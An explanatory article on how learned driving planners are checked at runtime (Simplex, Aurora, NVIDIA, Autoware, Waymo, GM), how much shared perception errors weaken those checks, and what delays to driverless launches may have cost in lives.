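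Each company's view also suits its business. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour a developer with years of driverless testing. Wayve sells its software to carmakers that don't want to pay for detailed maps and a second, rule-based system. Tesla has already sold millions of cars that have only cameras, so it needs cameras and a good neural network to be enough.

Tesla's driverless Cybercabs are a more direct test than any of these arguments. At a trade fair in Shanghai in 2025, Tesla's staff said the car relies entirely on cameras and an end-to-end network. If Cybercabs matched Waymo's crash rate over tens of millions of miles, it would be hard to argue that such systems can't be safe enough. But outsiders can't compare them until Tesla publishes its driverless mileage.

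## How is a learned planner checked while the car drives?

A runtime checker tests each trajectory the planner proposes while the car drives, and can reject it. Waymo checks every trajectory with software that sits between its learned planner and the car's controls, and Aurora, NVIDIA, GM and Autoware describe designs with the same purpose. One of the hardest problems with a learned planner is working out why it chose a trajectory, but a checker can test whether the trajectory crosses a kerb without that explanation.

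### The Simplex architecture

The idea is older than the self-driving industry. In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a more trustworthy one. In a thesis that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) explains this design, the Simplex architecture, as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts:

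- a high-performance controller, which normally runs the system but comes with no guarantee of safety
- a safe controller, which is simple and handles dangerous situations
- a monitor, which decides which controller is in charge

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They can run the fast program, prevent it from adding, changing or deleting items, and check that its output is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, so engineers can replace that program without repeating the proof.

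A driving command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. In Sha's solution, the monitor rejects only commands that might take the system outside the range of states in which it can be kept stable. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal control software and a simpler backup based on the older 747's controls. The aircraft should stay within the conditions that the backup can handle.

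The simplest safe controller brakes to a stop. A car travelling at 20 m/s that takes 0.1 seconds to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 35 metres to stop. If the monitor steps in when the car is 30 metres from a stationary lorry, the car hits the lorry at 29 km/h even though the brakes work perfectly. The monitor therefore has to act at the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision, which may be well before the scene looks dangerous. When the obstacle is a moving car ahead, the safe-distance formula in RSS can set the threshold.

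Developers thus had a published method for using an untrusted planner six years before the Urban Challenge. But a checker can only block dangerous actions, not make a poor planner drive well, so the method offered little benefit while learned planners drove worse than hand-written rules.

### Aurora's invariants

Chris Urmson, lead author on the Boss paper, co-founded Aurora. In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (2024), he separates clear legal rules from matters of judgement. The Texas traffic code requires drivers to stop at red lights, so Aurora's engineers write this as an invariant, a condition that must always hold. The traffic code doesn't specify how quickly to slow down when another driver cuts in, so the software learns that from expert drivers.

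Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes how the two fit together:

1. The software proposes a broad set of trajectories, leaving out any that a truck could not physically drive.
2. It ranks them. A learned model gives higher scores to trajectories that an expert driver would be more likely to choose, while guardrails enforce requirements that are too complex for the first step. For example, the truck must not avoid one collision by causing another.
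3. The truck follows the best trajectory until the planning loop produces the next one.

Many of the invariants cover rare events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down an interstate. Expert drivers may never have encountered such an event, so recordings of their driving are little help.

Unlike Simplex, Aurora's design makes the checks part of the planner. When a trajectory fails a check, the truck follows another candidate instead of switching to a second controller. Bagnell doesn't describe what the truck does if every candidate breaks an invariant.

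The invariants also help explain why Aurora rejected single-network driving after building and extensively testing such a system. A single network makes faults hard to trace, and it may not represent the things engineers need to write rules about. Bagnell points out that engineers can write "don't depart the roadway" only if the software represents the roadway in a meaningful way. Urmson expects developers of single networks to keep adding code to correct the output, for instance to enforce a full stop where people usually roll through, until nobody can maintain the added code.

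Tesla dealt with that problem through its choice of training examples, so patches aren't the only solution, but training doesn't guarantee a stop the way an invariant can. Aurora has a commercial interest in the comparison, and neither article gives results from Aurora's tests of a single network. According to Urmson, Aurora has used transformer-style models on the road since 2021, a date missing from the company's other account. That was about two years before Tesla replaced its hand-written planner.

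### A second driving system in reserve

NVIDIA's design is closer to Simplex. NVIDIA says that in its DRIVE AV software, a learned end-to-end system does the core driving while a classical safety system runs in parallel. The classical system has its own perception and planner. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows that the control stage receives either a validated plan from the learned system or a fallback plan from the classical one.

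NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that if the system isn't very confident in the circumstances, a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" (TechInformed, 2026). Confidence alone would be a weak test, because a network can be confident and wrong. The diagram also includes safety guardrails, and NVIDIA lists automatic emergency braking among its rule-based functions but doesn't specify which limits a plan must meet to count as validated.

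Switching on low confidence also means that the simpler planner takes over in the scenes that are hardest for the more capable one. It may not drive through them any better, although it can slow down. According to Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha argued in 2001 that reliability depends more on a simple, dependable core than on having different programs. A fallback that is itself a full perception and planning system is simpler than the network beside it, but still complex.

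The first car with this software, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, offers only Level 2 driver assistance. NVIDIA describes a similar pairing in the new Mercedes S-Class, whose architecture it calls ready for Level 4.

Autoware has published the most precise list of checks. Its *Detailed architectural interface* describes a selector that receives candidate plans from Autoware's planners. The selector's "safety gate" removes any plan that fails a check on the vehicle's physical limits, map boundaries that the car may not cross, traffic lights or crosswalks. The selector then scores the remaining plans on safety risk, the kind of planner that produced them and, optionally, quality.

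As a backup, a minimal rule-based planner follows the centre of the lane, so there may still be a usable candidate when the learned ones fail. Autoware's built-in checks don't include distance from other vehicles, but developers can add their own checks. The current release doesn't start the selector, so Autoware can't yet provide evidence of how well this works in everyday use.

### Learned checkers

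Waymo's validation layer tests each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that such caution is needed because even the best AI models hallucinate, and a car can't try again the way a chatbot can.

This checker is partly learned. Waymo calls it "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. Checking a limit on braking needs no learning, but the checker may use learning to forecast what other people will do, which it needs to judge whether a path risks a collision. Waymo therefore can't rely on Sha's argument that the checker is simple enough to prove correct, and has to test the checker as well as the planner.

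*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes GM's approach of that name, a system that learns end to end but also produces readable tracks of road users and a map. Guardrails then enforce physical limits, drivable space and safety margins on the planned trajectories. Agarwal, who directs GM's onboard autonomy work, warns that adding guardrails to a single network makes it safer but leaves it hard to inspect and validate, which is why GM also wants the readable outputs.

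| Design | What the checks cover | What happens after a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Physical feasibility, traffic-law invariants, new collisions | The truck follows another candidate |
| NVIDIA | Confidence, safety guardrails | The classical system's plan takes over |
| Autoware | Vehicle limits, map boundaries, traffic lights, crosswalks | The selector ranks the remaining candidates |
| Waymo | Physical limits, traffic laws, collision risk | Not stated |
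| GM | Physical limits, drivable space, safety margins | Not stated |

Waymo and GM don't explain what their cars do when the checker rejects a plan, and an outsider would need to know this to assess their designs. When a checker correctly rejects a dangerous lane change, the car still needs a safer alternative at that moment.

### When the planner and checker make the same mistake

Suppose a planner proposes an unsafe path once every 10,000 miles and the checker misses 1% of unsafe paths. If the two fail independently, an unsafe path gets through once every million miles.

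Now suppose that 20% of the unsafe proposals come from perception errors that the checker shares. For example, if the perception software misses a cyclist, the planner may propose a path through the cyclist's position, and the checker will find nothing in the way. In a million miles the planner makes 100 unsafe proposals. The checker misses all 20 that come from shared errors and 1% of the other 80, so 20.8 get through, or one in about 48,000 miles. The checker makes the car about five times safer instead of a hundred times.

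| Share of unsafe proposals that come from shared errors | Unsafe paths that get through per million miles | One in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1,000,000 miles |
| 1% | 2.0 | 500,000 miles |
| 5% | 6.0 | 168,000 miles |
| 20% | 20.8 | 48,000 miles |

Improving the checker's logic hardly helps. If it missed only 0.1% of the unshared cases, the last figure would rise from 48,000 miles to about 50,000. Giving the checker a separate source of information would help much more.

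*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about a checker that guards against errors in a learned obstacle detector. If the checker also uses information from an earlier stage that feeds the detector, a single fault at that stage can corrupt both the checker and the detector, and the original guarantee no longer holds. The paper does allow the checker to use the learned system's estimate of the lanes, because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's output.

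That permission deserves some caution because, in their test system, one network produces both the lane and obstacle outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so an error early in the network could affect both. Their definition of independence doesn't exclude this.

In some commercial designs, too, the planner and its checker may share errors. Waymo says the decoder that generates its trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". The validation layer may also use other information, so this doesn't prove that the decoder and the validation layer fail together. At GM, the same readable tracks and maps can feed both the trajectory generator and the guardrails. NVIDIA's separate perception system should reduce the problem, but glare could still blind both systems if they use the same cameras.

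Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in late 2026, after the company had described the layer that checks every trajectory. Public accounts don't show whether the layer had no suitable rule, didn't receive information about the closure, or miscalculated the risk.

### False alarms

A checker must also let safe trajectories through. At 25 miles per hour, a car that generates ten trajectories a second produces about 14 million in 10,000 miles. If the checker wrongly rejects one in a million, it will raise about 14 false alarms for every unsafe proposal in the earlier example.

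A false alarm can be dangerous if it makes the car brake hard in front of another driver. Engineers may also weaken the check to avoid false alarms, as Uber's did when they added the one-second wait before braking.

Engineers can reduce the harm by matching the response to the danger. Bansal and colleagues' checker brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane. Aurora and Autoware also have the milder option of rejecting a candidate plan, which does little harm if another is almost as good.

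### When stopping is dangerous

A fallback is easier to write for a car than for the 777 because a car can stop, while the 777's backup has to keep the aircraft flying. But stopping isn't always safe, since a stationary car is a hazard in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing. Cruise's taxi worsened a pedestrian's injuries by carrying out a manoeuvre that its engineers had intended as a safe response.

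This affects the proof behind these designs. Bansal and colleagues prove that their system always chooses a safe action by considering each action it can return:

- It returns the planner's first proposal only if the proposal passes the check.
- If the proposal fails, the planner may try again with the broken limits spelled out, and the system returns the new proposal only if it passes.
- Otherwise, the system returns the fallback, which they assume is safe.

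The proof is correct, but it depends on the check being sound and on a safe fallback always being available. On a real road, whether one is available depends partly on other drivers. For example, braking is not a safe fallback when a lorry is following too closely to stop in time.

A checker can handle some of these cases by requiring an escape route before it accepts a manoeuvre. In simulations for *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), an unchecked car changed lanes too optimistically and crashed 5.3 seconds into the scene. With the check, the software planned an emergency path to follow after the lane change and worked out everywhere the other car might be in the worst case. The path overlapped that area, so the software rejected the lane change.

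*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that checks the trajectories a learned planner proposes. If the software rejects them, it looks for a recovery trajectory, and if it can't find an acceptable one, it brakes. Because braking is the last resort, it doesn't have to pass the test that the other trajectories must pass, so it doesn't come with the same assurance.

### The officer and the red light

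"Stop at red lights" is one of the easiest traffic rules to write as an invariant, but even it has exceptions. If a police officer waves a car through a red light, the car should go. A checker programmed only with the red-light rule would reject the correct trajectory and leave the car blocking the junction.

Engineers could add an exception for traffic officers, but the checker would then have to recognise an officer, tell which driver a gesture is for, and remember the instruction if a bus briefly hides the officer. A situation like that last one led to one of Waymo's recalls. All three tasks are hard to write as formulas. Waymo uses its slower vision-language model to interpret hand signals. The checker would share the planner's mistakes if it relied on the same interpretation, but ignoring officers would sometimes make it enforce the wrong rule.

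Similar problems arise when a car must cross a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry. Simple checks work best for limits with few exceptions, such as how hard the tyres can grip or whether a solid object is in the way. These checks cover many of the worst crashes but only a small part of good driving.

### What experiments have measured

Bansal and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of adding a checker to TransFuser++, a learned end-to-end driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The checker was a conventional program that detected obstacles with lidar and could stop the car.

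The researchers imitated a planner missing an obstacle by recording a planner's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: runs that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With checker | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
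| With checker that also uses lane estimates | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The checker prevented every collision, but it also stopped the car for harmless obstacles in nine runs out of ten. Adding lane estimates removed most of these false alarms. Runs that reached the end took about 15 seconds with either version of the checker and 10.5 seconds without one, partly because the learned system alone drove too fast for the checker to guarantee a stop.

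That speed limit comes from the lidar program. It can guarantee to detect an object only if the object is tall enough for its distance, according to a formula of the form

minimum height = k × distance + b

Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The program is then certain to detect a half-metre-tall object only if it is within 30 metres. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in that distance from at most 68 km/h, even if it responds instantly. A simple detector is easier to verify, but it may force the car to drive more slowly than the complex system would allow.

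In a separate test in nuPlan, when a planner missed an obstacle, the checker sent it that information and had it plan again instead of stopping the car at once. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. The single network in CARLA couldn't accept such information, so a planner with readable inputs has an advantage here too.

These results show that a checker can prevent a particular kind of crash when the planner is certain to make the mistake, but not how often real planners make it. The tests had no other traffic, clear weather, perfect sensors and stationary obstacles. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem, and such traffic is much of what makes an unprotected left turn difficult.

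Evidence from public roads is weaker still. Outsiders can't tell how much of Waymo's low crash rate is due to the validation layer rather than the planner unless they know how many trajectories the layer rejected and what would have happened without it. None of the five developers reports either in its account. Waymo could estimate what would have happened by replaying the rejections in simulation with the layer switched off.

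### What a partial check adds to a safety case

An incomplete checker can still make a safety case easier to build. With a hand-written check on pedestrian crossings, the developer can claim that the car won't drive into a crossing where it has detected a pedestrian, without explaining how the network works. Whether perception detects every pedestrian is a separate problem that needs its own evidence.

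The claim also holds after the planner is retrained. Sha points out that the sorting system stays correct with any new sorting program, or even with a person doing the sorting. Similarly, a new release of the planner can't drive the car through the crossing while the check is working, so the developer doesn't have to prove this again. This partly solves the problem that every software update weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

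Aviation provides a precedent for this kind of safety argument. Sha describes an autopilot, certified to the highest level of software assurance, that takes steering commands from a flight guidance system. The guidance system is certified two levels lower because it is too complex to certify any higher, but the flight control system as a whole must still meet the highest level.

A precise failure rate is harder to claim for a checker. If it catches all 300 unsafe trajectories in a test, a developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such trajectories. The planner in the example would produce 300 unsafe trajectories in about 3 million miles. A developer could show the one-in-a-million rate directly by driving that distance without a failure, so the checker saves testing only if engineers can produce unsafe trajectories deliberately, in simulation or by inserting faults.

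But inserting faults only into the planner doesn't test for perception errors that the planner and checker share. The checker could catch 99% of the inserted faults and still miss a fifth of the unsafe proposals on the road. The developer would then claim one unsafe path per million miles when the true rate was one per 48,000. Engineers therefore need to insert faults into the sensors and perception as well, and measure how often the planner and checker fail together.

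*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats runtime checks as a complement to testing and verification, especially where a realistic learned system can't be fully verified. This reasoning is harder to apply to learned checkers, such as Waymo's, than to hand-written ones. Bansal and colleagues read ISO 26262 and DO-178C as prohibiting a safety layer from relying on unverifiable learned outputs. Waymo may have good test results for its checker, but a safety case that depends on those results needs evidence about both the learned planner and the learned checker, and about how often both are wrong at once.

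## What did the caution cost?

Safety cases, test miles and checkers take years to produce, and people keep driving in the meantime. In 2016 more than 37,000 people died on American roads. If keeping learned components out of planning delayed driverless cars, it also contributed to some later deaths.

### Three companies' routes to driverless service

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Its count of miles without a human driver starts eleven years later, in 2020.

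Tesla's driver-assistance system was on the road by 2016. According to a Chinese newspaper report, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026), Tesla began offering taxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and opened rides without monitors to the public in January 2026.

Wayve, founded in 2017, has no driverless service yet. Transport for London approved up to 15 of Wayve's vehicles for a one-year trial with a licensed driver at the wheel (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*).

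| | Waymo | Tesla | Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2009 | Driver assistance on the road by 2016 | 2017 |
| First driverless service | 2020 | January 2026 | None yet |
| Time taken | 11 years | About 10 years | 9 years so far |
| Driverless service areas | 13 (November 2026) | 6 (July 2026) | None |
| Vehicles | About 4,000 (October 2026) | Over 1,300 (December 2026) | Up to 15, supervised |
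| Driverless miles per week | 3.9 million (spring 2026 average) | 558,000 (best week to mid-October 2026) | None |

Waymo was driving about seven times as far as Tesla across the country when Elon Musk declared that the race "was never a real contest." He said this after Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week, compared with Waymo's 406,000, but Waymo's figure was a weekly average from the spring. The mileage figures come from *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

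The other figures are rougher. Waymo keeps its exact fleet sizes private (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), and the total of 4,000 comes from *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists 13 operating areas, while *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) lists 14 cities.

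Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla's total comes from a website that relies partly on crowd-sourced sightings. Texas alone had 1,507 registered Tesla taxis in mid-November, against 1,321 for Waymo, but IT之家 warns in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) that a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet.

Tesla has nevertheless grown quickly. In early June it had 42 registered taxis in Texas and only about 20 running without monitors. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, whereas Tesla announced the same total about 18 months after its first taxi rides. The comparison is too favorable to Tesla, because Waymo started before the deep learning boom and Tesla could draw on years of data from its customers' cars. Tesla also did not say whether its 10 million miles include supervised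 ones.

### What caused the delays

Nobody has published a breakdown of these delays by cause. Comparing the three companies doesn't separate the causes either, because the companies differ in planner, sensors, maps, money and permits. The evidence does put some limits on each explanation.

A learned planner probably would not have brought Waymo's 2020 launch forward. Waymo's researchers had built one in 2018 and judged it not yet competitive. Earlier and heavier investment in learned planning might have produced a better planner sooner, but there is no way to tell how much sooner.

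Tesla is the best evidence that learned planning can save time, because it removed the monitors only two years after customers began to receive its learned planner. But by July 2026 it had driven just over 380,000 miles without supervision, only about a quarter of the crash-free distance needed to show a crash rate below that of human drivers. Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" over those miles (Compton (2026), *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). 刘 reports that some observers blamed software for the small fleet, and that Musk was waiting for a better version before expanding.

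Zhou Guang, by contrast, told the same newspaper that better models matter most for growth, and that self-driving cannot depend on rules and prior information in the long run. Zhou is chief executive of DeepRoute.ai, a Chinese driving-software company that sells such models.

Sensors and maps affect the cost of each car and each new city. Analysts at the Chinese investment bank CICC credit Tesla's cameras and simpler maps with lowering its costs. But detailed maps did not prevent Waymo from expanding from six metropolitan areas in February, when Fortune (2026) reported on its plans, to 13 in September. Waymo had planned to launch in 20 new cities during the year, and public accounts don't explain the shortfall.

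Money more clearly limits how large a fleet can grow than when it can launch. Waymo has borrowed $5 billion and plans to use some of it to reach 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, adds that expansion also requires remote staff. Wang Haojun, finance chief of the Chinese driverless-taxi company Pony.ai, similarly says that cheaper cars help little if charging, insurance, parking and maintenance costs stay high.

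The effect of permits is clearest in California. In July, Tesla ran taxis without monitors in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa but kept a safety driver in its San Francisco Bay Area cars under a California permit (Juurikas, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*). The planner's design probably doesn't explain that difference. But safety assurance can also delay a permit, because a regulator may want more evidence of safety before granting one.

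Too little assurance also causes delays. Waymo had opened freeway service in five of its 13 areas, but temporarily lost it in all five after California's order in November.

### How many lives does waiting cost?

After working out the test mileage for a driverless fleet, Nidhi Kalra wrote *The Enemy of Good* (2017) with David Groves of the research organisation RAND. It models how many people would die under different rules for putting driverless cars on sale. One rule allowed sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver, while stricter rules required them to be 75% or 90% safer.

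Kalra and Groves's model had eight variables, including how fast buyers replace their cars, how fast driverless cars improve, whether people travel more as a result, and how much safer ordinary cars become. They tried 500 combinations, and the 10% rule saved more lives over the long term in every one. It also saved more over the short term in "nearly all conditions", according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

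RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two cases in detail:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Cars reach about 90% better | 2035 | By launch |
| Cars drive 80% of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

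A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from. The number of lives saved in a year is roughly

deaths without driverless cars × their share of miles × their safety advantage

If 37,000 people die on the roads each year, cars that drive 5% of the miles and are 10% safer than human drivers save 185 lives a year. Once they drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer, they save about 26,600. An early launch therefore saves few people in its first years. Almost all the benefit comes from reaching the later stage sooner, which an early launch makes possible because sales begin earlier and the cars improve by driving more.

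Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, when RAND published the report. RAND disclosed this and said neither the spouse nor the company had influenced the work.

The two cases differ by 520,000 lives over a 20-year delay, or about 26,000 a year. It would be wrong to attribute that loss to hand-coded planners, because the figure assumes that private driverless cars eventually do most of the country's driving. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, a distance over which human drivers would cause about two deaths. By Waymo's own comparison with human drivers, its fleet avoids about 630 injury crashes a year. A year without a service of that size would therefore mean about 630 more injury crashes and at most about two more deaths. The larger losses would occur only if a delay now also delayed mass use decades later.

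### Objections to launching early

Kalra accepts that a bad crash could undo the benefit. She told RAND that a backlash "could grind the industry to a halt" and that the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Fortune cites evidence that people hold self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers, which makes a backlash more likely.

So far, crashes have stopped individual companies but not the whole field. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service the year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo continued to expand. A death caused by the largest operator might have a wider effect.

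Another objection is that experimental cars endanger people who never agreed to the risk, such as the pedestrians struck in the Uber and Cruise crashes. Human drivers do too, so the objection would be much weaker if driverless cars reduced everyone's risk. But they could reduce total deaths without doing that. Suppose human drivers would kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, and driverless cars would kill 60 and 30. Total deaths would fall by 10%, enough to satisfy the permissive rule, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half.

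The cars may also not improve as the model assumes. RAND expected them to learn faster by driving more miles in more varied conditions. Waymo's scaling results support this, although Codevilla and colleagues found that more hours of ordinary driving could make a network worse. Developers can collect those miles without removing the driver. In 2017 they had only small test fleets, but Tesla now also learns from its customers' supervised driving. So a strict rule for driverless cars slows learning less now than it would have in 2017, though supervised driving has its own risks.

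The most serious practical difficulty, which Kalra also raised, is that nobody can tell when a car has become 10% safer. Confirming with 95% confidence that such a fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers would take about 22 billion miles by the method in *Driving to Safety*, or 110 years at Waymo's pace. Driving 275 million miles without a death would also be enough to confirm this for a fleet, and would take Waymo about 16 months, but even a fleet that was 90% safer would have only about a 74% chance of doing it. The permissive rule saves more lives in the model, but a regulator applying it could easily allow cars that are worse than human drivers.

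The argument for early launch supports using whichever planner first makes a car safer than one driven by a person, whether engineers wrote the planner or trained it. So even if early launch is right, it doesn't follow that developers should have used learned planners earlier.

### Lessons for other kinds of AI

Missy Cummings, an automation researcher at George Mason University who had worked at NHTSA, is the most prominent writer to apply this history to AI in general. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she links AI in American cars to at least 25 deaths and criticises industry and government for lacking technical understanding. The count includes driver assistance and isn't adjusted for mileage, so it can't show whether these systems are more dangerous than human drivers.

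Cummings, in *Deploying AI*, a set of slides, lists five lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker". Crash and recall files contain an example of each:

- Human errors in coding replace human errors in operation. Uber's engineers chose the one-second wait before braking.
- Failures can be surprising. A change to Waymo's forecasts made its cars pass stopped school buses.
- Estimates of probability are no substitute for judgement under uncertainty. A Waymo car detected water that might be too deep and drove into it.
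- Maintaining AI matters as much as creating it. Waymo had to issue a second recall over closed freeway lanes within months of correcting the first fault.
- Developers need to understand the effects on the whole system. One Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then left because a remote worker gave it the wrong answer.

The first lesson weakens an argument that RAND and many others make for driverless cars, that human error causes more than 90% of crashes. Removing the driver doesn't reduce crashes by that much if engineers make new errors. Waymo's record suggests that replacing drivers' errors with engineers' errors can still be worthwhile.

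In *Autonomous Vehicles Are Driving Blind*, the journalist Julia Angwin (2023) argued that distant scenarios of human extinction were distracting many regulators from the harm self-driving cars were already doing. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf told her that such theories were "a distraction tactic". Regulators have since investigated Waymo and Tesla and adopted global rules for automated driving, so concern about future AI has not prevented them from acting on cars, though it may have slowed them.

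Driving is easier to judge than many other tasks people give AI. Researchers can compare a car's crash rate with that of human drivers, but an AI model that answers any question a user types has no equivalent benchmark. Traffic law settles at least some of what a car should do. Crashes usually leave damage, injuries and a police report, whereas bad advice from a chatbot may leave no record to count. A developer can also keep a driverless car off freeways or out of the snow, while a general-purpose model has no such limits on the situations it will meet. The methods used to judge cars may therefore provide much weaker evidence about other AI systems.

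The comparison is limited, however, because a car has to act within a fraction of a second and cannot undo a collision, while a person can often check an AI model's report or code before anyone relies on it.
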